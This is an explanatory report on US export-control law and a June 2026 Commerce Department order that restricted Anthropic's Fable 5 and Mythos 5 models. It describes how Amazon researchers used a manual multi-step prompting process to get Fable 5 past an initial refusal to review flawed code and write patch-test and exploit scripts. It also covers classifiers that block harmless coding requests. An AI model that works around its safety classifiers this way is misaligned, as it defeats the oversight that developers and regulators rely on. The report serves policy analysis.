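# Regulating an AI Model as a Cyberweapon: Classification and Export Control of Frontier Models

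## What export control is and what a frontier model is

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered the AI company Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department acted under export-control law, which requires a government license before certain goods, software or know-how can go to foreign countries or foreign persons. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers instead of trying to sort users by nationality, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, defended the order the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* paraphrases him as saying that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

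### From the list to the license

Three US departments share control of exports. The Treasury runs economic sanctions against particular countries, companies and people, the State Department controls weapons, and the Commerce Department controls dual-use items, meaning items with both civilian uses and military or other security uses. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) traces the Commerce Department's power to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), under which those security uses include terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and law enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, exercises this power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

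BIS's *Part 734* sets the scope of the EAR, which cover nearly everything located in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, apart from some exclusions such as published information and the results of fundamental research. An "item" is a commodity, software or "technology", which here means only information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain another item. Services are not items. Most items covered by the EAR can be exported without a license, because a license is required only where another rule imposes that requirement.

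A thermal camera, for example, makes a picture from heat, which can help a firefighter find a person in a smoke-filled room or a soldier find one in the dark. A US manufacturer with a foreign order first looks for the camera on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The number for one common group of thermal cameras is 6A003. The 6 stands for lasers and sensors, the A for equipment, and 003 falls in the block BIS reserves for national-security controls. An item that fits no entry is labeled EAR99. Most commercial products are EAR99 and generally need no license, according to the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration.

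The manufacturer then checks the Country Chart, a table with countries down the side and reasons for control across the top. If there is an X where the buyer's country meets the camera's reason for control, the sale needs a license unless an exception covers it. BIS's *Part 738* gives the example of a hypothetical $10,000 item being shipped to Chad. The chart has an X for Chad in the relevant national-security column and none in the anti-terrorism column, but a single X is enough to require a license. An exception for low-value shipments covers that item only up to $5,000, so the exporter must find another exception or apply for a license.

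BIS reviews license applications together with other departments. It handled about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, against a statutory benchmark of 90, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. Before refusing an application, BIS sends the applicant its reasons, and the refusal takes effect 45 days later unless BIS accepts the applicant's response. A license can also come with conditions, such as which records the exporter must keep.

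An exporter who skips all this risks prosecution. BIS's *Penalties* lists a criminal maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. The civil maximum, which does not require a criminal conviction, was $374,474 per violation in 2025 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which makes it illegal for other firms to join it in any transaction subject to the EAR.

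The camera maker Teledyne FLIR received a lighter penalty, a $1 million fine. According to Mondaq's *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports*, BIS alleged that the company had caused nine unlicensed shipments of 6A003 cameras from a Swedish affiliate to China. For most destinations, the EAR do not apply to a foreign-made product if controlled US parts make up a quarter of its value or less, and part of the problem was that FLIR had miscalculated this share. BIS also alleged that, in a project with a Chinese maker of civilian drones, FLIR had set prices to stay under the threshold.

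### Weapons and the State Department

When a thermal sensor is built into a rifle sight, the State Department controls its export instead, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the stricter rules for military items on the US Munitions List. Igor Panchernikov, a former member of the Air Force Reserves, received 27 months in prison for conspiring to send thermal riflescopes and night-vision goggles to Russia without a license, according to the Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Serviceman Sentenced to 27 Months in Prison*. An item that only the State Department controls falls outside the EAR, so classification determines which department an exporter must ask for a license. Classification also affects what can be controlled, because the Munitions List includes defense services as well as defense articles.

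### Control by list, control by use

License requirements under the Commerce Control List don't depend on the particular buyer. A 6A003 camera needs the same license for a hospital and for an army in the same country, though BIS may well decide the two applications differently. End-use and end-user controls, by contrast, depend on what the buyer will do with the item or who the buyer is, and can apply even to an EAR99 item. BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) includes, for instance, restrictions on microprocessors for military end uses and military end users. It also contains the rules for the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exports need a license. BIS added 142 names to the list in 2025. In early 2026 it fined Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories, $252 million for exporting to a company on the list.

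Exporters must check for themselves whether these prohibitions apply. Ignorance is a weak defense, because the EAR defines "knowledge" of a fact to include awareness that it is highly probable, and BIS may infer that awareness from a company's efforts not to find out. BIS can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that a named transaction now needs a license, without any public rulemaking first. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review explains that the June order took this form.

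Many entries on the Commerce Control List come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about forty countries, including the United States, agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items. Each country then writes the entries into its own law, so exporters in other member countries face similar rules for a listed item. But a letter from BIS imposes no new duties on the recipient's foreign competitors.

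### Exports that stay in the country

Under the EAR, revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The act of revealing, called a "release", can happen through a conversation, a document or an inspection, but only if the foreign person actually learns the technology or sees the source code.

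If a colleague at the camera factory shows the controlled production drawings to a French engineer on a work visa, the company has exported them to France, and it needs a license if sending the same drawings to Paris would require one. BIS's *Deemed Exports* confirms that the rule stops applying to her once she becomes a lawful permanent resident. In the EAR, "foreign person" and "foreign national" both mean anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. The terms also cover foreign governments and companies not organized under US law.

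The ITAR have their own version of the rule, with a stricter test of nationality. Under the EAR, only the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts, but under the ITAR, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a release to her is an export to every country of which she is or has been a citizen.

For software, the deemed-export rule covers source code, the instructions that programmers write, but not object code, the version that a machine runs. A foreign employee in the United States may therefore use a controlled program even when she is not allowed to read its source code.

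### The parts of a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its developer trains it by having a computer adjust an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's answers are good. The weights and the architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers combine, make up the whole working model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own suitable computers, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Some developers, though not Anthropic, publish their weights for anyone to download, and models released this way are called open-weight models.

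The source code, which is separate from the weights, consists of the programs that the developer's engineers write to train and run the model. A thief who had the code but not the weights would still have to pay for the training.

Customers of a hosted model get neither. The model runs on the provider's servers, and users send prompts and receive answers over the internet. The provider can log the exchange, refuse it, or turn the service off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. Anthropic also keeps 30 days of traffic from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to look for attacks. Access to a hosted model is often indirect, though. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned the law firm's clients that a sales platform or a coding tool may pass requests to a model automatically, so a company's foreign staff may be using it without logging in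 to it.

The outputs are whatever the model sends back, and nobody can list them in advance. The same service may return a cover letter to one user and working attack software to another. Outputs can also be used to copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In this process, called distillation, a developer trains one model on a great many answers from another. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to distill its models on behalf of competitors in authoritarian countries.

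Safeguards are measures meant to keep a model from giving dangerous help. Some developers train the model to refuse. Others add classifiers, which are AI systems that monitor the model's traffic and intervene when a request looks like misuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. It is universal if it unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior and narrow otherwise. Because a classifier is separate from the model, someone who stole the model's weights could run the model without it.

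### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, as both Anthropic and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stated at the launch on June 9. They differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier detects a risky request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic said this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests.

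One set of weights can yield several products with quite different risks. Mythos 5 has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure operators through Project Glasswing, which it runs with the US government. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cybersecurity ones still in place.

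The practical difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 depends on how well the classifiers work. In Anthropic's tests, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. Deliberate attempts to break the safeguards are better evidence. Outside testers whom Anthropic offered a reward for breaking them found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress toward one in a short first trial. Anthropic thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

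### Why finding flaws helps both sides

Suppose a program sets aside room for a user name of 64 characters and never checks the length. A longer name spills into the neighboring memory, and a carefully built one can make the computer run instructions hidden in it. A model that is good at reading code can find the missing check. The programmer who maintains the software can then add the check, which may take a single line. An attacker who learns of the same flaw can write an exploit, meaning code or a method that takes advantage of a flaw.

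An attacker and a maintainer looking for a software flaw do the same work until they find it, and they may type the same question. A request for an exploit does not identify the attacker either, because a maintainer may want one to prove that the flaw is real and that the repair stops the exploit. Export-control law calls one product of this work "intrusion software", meaning software specially designed or modified to evade a computer's monitoring or defeat its protections, and then to extract or alter data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside.

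Anthropic first dealt with this by limiting access. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, only to a select group that included Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and patch flaws in critical software before hackers discovered them (Center for Internet Security, *What States Need to Know About Mythos*, 2026). The head start is valuable because every organization that runs the software can still be attacked through a flaw until it installs the patch.

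## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The main dates of the episode come from two public statements by Anthropic and two Commerce Department letters that reporters obtained. Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the day of the order and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) on the day it ended. The rest, including who warned the government and what officials told Anthropic by phone, comes mostly from unnamed sources who spoke to reporters.

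| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. |
| Friday, June 12, 5:21 p.m. Eastern | Anthropic receives the first letter, then disables both models for all users. |
| Friday, June 26 | A second letter exempts named organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5. |
| Tuesday, June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models. |
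| Wednesday, July 1 | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide. |

News reports often use "Mythos" for both Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, and Mythos 5, released in June. The order covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but none of Anthropic's other models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, puts the letters one week apart, but they are dated two weeks apart.

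### Amazon's warning and the Friday deadline

Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It is less certain whether US officials also approved the launch. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, cites a person close to the company who said they had. The source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic gave notice of the release several times and the government did not object.

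The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its cloud computing. On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials and shared a report in which its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Axios reported from unnamed sources. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026) cites unnamed people who said Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke directly to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They also said the White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the findings, and that the NSA believed someone could remove the model's guardrails.

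Amazon has not confirmed any of this. A spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that Amazon does not share the details. Anthropic later said on the record that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers. It is still unclear whether Amazon ran its tests at the government's request.

Accounts of Friday, June 12 conflict on how long Anthropic had to respond. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to get the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. Eastern call giving the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. If that is right, the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. and the letter arrived almost three hours later.

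Officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke by phone that day. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico report that relies on unnamed officials, Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to pulling the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

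### What the letter required and what it left out

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, according to the Harvard Law Review. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, addressed to Amodei. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for an individual license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

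HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the letter required a license to send a model out of the United States, send it from one foreign country to another, pass it on within a foreign country, or release it to a foreign person inside the United States. Anthropic could apply through BIS's ordinary online portal. The requirement would last until another letter revised or withdrew it. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach.

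Lutnick used the term "foreign person", which in the EAR excludes lawful permanent residents, so some reports were wrong to describe the order as reserving the models for US citizens. A green-card holder on Anthropic's staff could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, while a colleague on a work visa could not. The rule also made no distinction between friendly and hostile countries, so a user in Canada needed the same license as a user in China. A customer with employees in Canada soon sued to have the order set aside.

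The letter gave much less explanation. Lutnick cited powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military-intelligence services. He wrote of an unacceptable risk that the models would be diverted to such services in countries including China and Russia, but he did not give the facts behind that risk. The Harvard Law Review noted that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and Anthropic complained that it had received no specific details of the security concern. Because Lutnick named a category of risk that the regulations recognize but did not say why these two models fell into it, Reuters could report that he had given a reason while Bloomberg reported that he had given none.

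On June 18, four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask for the factual basis for the finding and the technical evaluations behind it. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem before the order, and what would lead the department to withdraw the order.

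### Whether Anthropic refused

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a post on X on June 13. He presented it as what he believed after talking with people inside and outside government, so it is a well-placed secondhand account and not an official finding.

Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate Fable from the cyber capabilities of Mythos. The administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks thought Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his argument that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. The blogger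 Manton Reece (2026) quotes him as writing, "The Admin did this reluctantly." Sacks wanted the model back on general release once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

Other officials, speaking anonymously, used harsher words. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had triggered the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

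Anthropic described the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of it, and that the jailbreaks it knew of gave "no Mythos-specific uplift", meaning no ability unique to Mythos. Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed that such a finding justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. Amodei and his colleagues had already made the point about other models by phone on the Friday, but Fortune (2026) reports that it failed to sway officials, who held that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities.

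The two sides agree that officials wanted the model taken down, and that Amodei argued the bypass was minor and did not take the model down. They dispute whether this amounts to refusing a reasonable safety request. Officials cited by Politico, who had no motive to flatter Amodei, said he asked for time and information, whereas Sacks's post describes a flat refusal. If Anthropic's source is right about the 90-minute deadline, Anthropic could probably have withdrawn the model in time that Friday afternoon but not fixed it, since it announced a fix 18 days later.

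The administration's motive is harder to judge. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused Pentagon contract terms that allowed use for "all lawful purposes", because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the June order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some frontier models may need export restrictions, said the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its reasons for the order.

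*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a single person familiar with the matter, who said that the White House acted partly on suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti, who writes for Semafor, added that it was unclear which group this was, how it had gained access, and how the White House had found out. Anthropic replied that it prohibits access to its products from within China, and that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

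*A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes this report as a suspicion that the group had used the jailbreak Amazon found, but Albergotti's story does not include that detail. Readers could also mistake two other incidents for the one Albergotti reported. In April, outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model of the time. And The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, relayed a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added around 50 firms to Project Glasswing and had not given the government the list for days. Officials then found that the list included a South Korean telecom company they suspected of ties to the Chinese government. It is unclear whether Albergotti's source had either incident in mind.

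### What Amazon's researchers showed

The most detailed descriptions of Amazon's findings come from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and once gave technical advice on the Wassenaar Arrangement. Anthropic gave her a copy of the research. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, she said that the researchers gave three Claude models batches of open-source code with known flaws and asked for a security review. Fable 5 refused at first, but the researchers used a manual, multi-step process to get it to produce automated scripts that could test whether a patch worked.

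In its first statement, on June 12, Anthropic described a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On June 30 it added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same work. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It listed eight, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much smaller than Fable 5. These were Anthropic's own tests, but the security professionals who signed an open letter against the order also said that other commercial and open-source models could reproduce the results.

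Moussouris concluded that the researchers had not bypassed the guardrails in any meaningful sense. She wrote that defenders need to ask a model to find a flaw, fix it and write a test that confirms the fix, and called this the most valuable thing AI can do for defensive security. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with what was in the report. Her judgment carries weight because she had read the research, although she got it from Anthropic and also signed the open letter.

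The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence against the officials' worry that someone had found a way past the barrier between Fable 5 and the abilities of Mythos 5. A technique that works on easy tasks might also work on hard ones that the weaker models can't do. Anthropic says this technique exposed no unique Mythos-level ability. The NSA's reported view suggests otherwise, but the reports came from unnamed people and gave no technical detail.

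Anthropic says Fable 5 refused such ordinary work because its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. They also block plainly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic calls the band of probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak unlocks requests in the safety margin, and sometimes ambiguous ones, but not plainly harmful ones. Anthropic classes the jailbreaks reported so far as minor. By the company's own examples, though, finding vulnerabilities is ambiguous, so Amazon's researchers seem to have got past the safety margin.

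Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, working with the government. It reports that the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too limited to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, not other jailbreaks. The classifier also causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. The classifier therefore fixed a gap in Fable 5's safeguards, but the information is still available from another model.

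The Commerce Department has its own testing center for AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the department's testers thought highly of the safeguards whose partial failure had led to the order. The order could still make sense to an official who thought that a model this capable needed more than strong safeguards, but nobody in the department has publicly made that argument.

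### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington the weekend after the order. On Monday, June 15, they met officials at the Commerce Department, joined by National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to a source in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick, while Amodei took a hands-off role, which helped reduce friction.

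Mythos 5 came back first. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Lutnick wrote to Brown on June 26 that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees, whom the first letter had barred from Anthropic's best models for two weeks. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the approved group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

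Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. This was probably because the government could check a list of names for Mythos 5, whereas the safety of Fable 5 depended on classifiers that Anthropic was still repairing. Lutnick has not explained the sequence.

The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the "alignment" of Fable with US interests. Fable 5 became available again the next day, but Mythos 5 remained closed to most people, as it had been before the order. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad, so officials kept some say over access after the legal requirement ended.

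In its announcement Anthropic set out four commitments to the government:

1. **Early access.** Before broad release of any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, designated government partners will receive both the model and its safeguards for testing, and Anthropic staff will work alongside the evaluators.
2. **Information sharing.** Anthropic will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share new safeguards for independent testing. Officials will see its threat reports before publication. It will also take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which President Trump's executive order of June 2 provides for.
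3. **Joint research.** Anthropic will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and will provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing.
4. **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and other developers toward a voluntary security and evaluation standard for frontier models.

The commitments are loosely worded. Anthropic did not say how early it would give access or how much computing power it would provide, and it did not promise to hold back a model if government testers objected. It also presented some of the commitments as a continuation of nearly two years of pre-release testing with US agencies. But the government did treat some promise as part of the bargain, since Lutnick cited in the second letter Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

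Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could obtain it

Amazon's finding would probably score low on the first criterion, given the tests on weaker models, and fairly low on the third, since it took several manual steps. The first criterion is essentially the argument Anthropic made to officials on June 12. Agreement on such a scale would therefore strengthen Anthropic's position in any similar dispute, which gives the government a reason to help write it.

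### OpenAI's limited release

On June 26, the day of the second letter, OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of trusted partners. The company said it had previewed the model's capabilities to the government and was limiting the release at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown, which quotes the announcement without naming OpenAI. OpenAI also said it had told the government about the partners' participation. Semafor described the group as government-approved, which suggests the government had a larger role.

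OpenAI restricted its release in response to a request, whereas Anthropic faced a license requirement. Two weeks earlier, an administration official had told Axios that other models on the market did not reach the level of Mythos, and that any future model that did would have to go through the administration first. OpenAI's release fits that policy. The company called the limit a "short-term step" and expected broader availability within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. Axios reported that OpenAI also said the government reviews of its model were not sustainable.

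Five U.S. senators (2026) addressed both cases in an August 3 letter to the administration, asking what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a developer, formally or informally, to change a model or face export controls. The question matters because a company that complies with a request has no order to challenge in court.

### The undersecretary's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary who runs BIS, said at a July budget hearing of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the first letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS does not need their formal sign-off for an is-informed letter.

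His answer is compatible with press accounts that the Treasury secretary, the national cyber director and the NSA all played a part that Friday. Even if those accounts are right, none of them had to approve the letter or put an objection on record.

When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about Jassy's reported call, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed the decision to an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When she pressed him on whether BIS had done that evaluation itself, he said it was a job for CAISI. His answer seems at odds with Anthropic's claim that CAISI thought highly of the safeguards, though CAISI could have judged the safeguards strong and the model dangerous.

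The June 2 executive order asks developers to share frontier models with the government voluntarily before release. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that developers who don't do so voluntarily now know that BIS can restrict how widely their models spread.

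## What AI developers have asked governments to do

In a June 13 post, David Sacks wrote that Anthropic had "widely promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon" and that the model "needed to be regulated as such". He added that the company had asked the government to regulate Mythos. He cited no document for these claims. The word "lobbied" comes from the paraphrase in Tom's Hardware.

In two documents published on June 10, Anthropic called for binding regulation of models like Mythos. Neither proposes classifying a model as a cyberweapon or putting one under export control, and no public testimony or interview has surfaced in which Anthropic asked for either. Company staff also spoke to officials in private. Nobody has published a full account of those conversations, so a private request remains possible.

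In 2025, Anthropic supported the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule in comments to the Commerce Department. The rule mainly limited exports of AI chips, and Anthropic's recommendations were about chips too. But Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the rule also briefly put model weights on the control list before President Trump rescinded it. Anthropic's support for a package that included export controls on some models is the nearest thing on the public record to a request that Mythos be treated as a weapon, but it falls far short of one.

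### The warnings about Mythos Preview

Sacks's account of how Anthropic described the model is better supported. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its *Project Glasswing* page lists eleven outside launch partners for the restricted release, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Nvidia, along with more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

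Anthropic also went to the government before it gave the model to anyone outside the company. An Anthropic official told Nextgov/FCW that the company had briefed senior officials on the model's full offensive and defensive capabilities (*Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations*, 2026). The briefings included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reported that the House Homeland Security Committee got a look at Mythos in May.

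Public accounts of Anthropic's briefings to officials describe the company explaining what its model could do, including its offensive uses, but mention no request for a particular law or license. Anthropic itself decided to hold the model back. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed out in April that no regulator could have required this or stopped the company from releasing the model to everyone.

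### Amodei's proposal for a power to block releases

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked for transparency. It supported state laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures, because it thought nobody yet knew enough about the risks to write good detailed rules. On June 10, the day after the launch of Fable 5 and two days before the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos Preview had made the risks undeniable and that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation of AI".

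Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Developers would have to submit any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power to a qualified third party for testing. The testers would look at four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or deter the release of a model that testing showed to be unacceptably risky. Amodei would limit that power to these four risks and wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

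The details are in the company's Advanced AI Framework, which came out with the essay. Anthropic (2026) would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency could act against one of them on four grounds:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
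- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards running.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models. In extreme cases it could restrict use of a model already on the market.

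Anthropic is more tentative about the power to block than Amodei's essay suggests. The framework gives lawmakers a range of options they could combine, and says they might start with something lighter. One option would make the agency go to court for any remedy. Another would bar it from acting on its own view of the risk. A third would require it to hold equally capable models to the same standard and would give developers that object quick judicial review.

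Under the stricter of these options, the June order could not have taken the form it did. The framework disqualifies evaluators with a financial interest in the developer, so a report from Amazon, an investor, would not have counted as an independent evaluation. Officials who feared an imminent catastrophe might still have obtained a temporary block, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. That block could have applied to every user, American or foreign.

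The order would also have had trouble meeting a standard of equal treatment. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, observed three days after the letter that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated the order. He called it a "standardless export letter" and presumed it was not what Amodei had in mind. On the night of the order, Anthropic repeated that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said this action did not meet that standard.

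Some passages in the essay do support Sacks. Amodei compares the strategic importance of AI with that of nuclear weapons, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* focuses on that comparison. He also expects that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes, perhaps quite soon, and may then need more aggressive regulation. But he places that stage in the future and warns against acting too early. He compares the models of June 2026, including Mythos, to cars, airplanes and drugs.

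### OpenAI and approval before release

OpenAI has moved away from supporting mandatory licensing. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create a new agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke licenses when necessary. Microsoft, then OpenAI's main backer, proposed licensing for the most capable models the same month. Two years later, when Senator Ted Cruz asked how a European-style system of prior approval would affect America's race with China, Altman said it would be "disastrous". By then, OpenAI had asked the White House for a voluntary federal partnership that would exempt companies from state AI laws.

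OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, falls between these positions. The company asks Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI would recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The next day OpenAI said that Altman would urge Congress not to require government approval of new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026).

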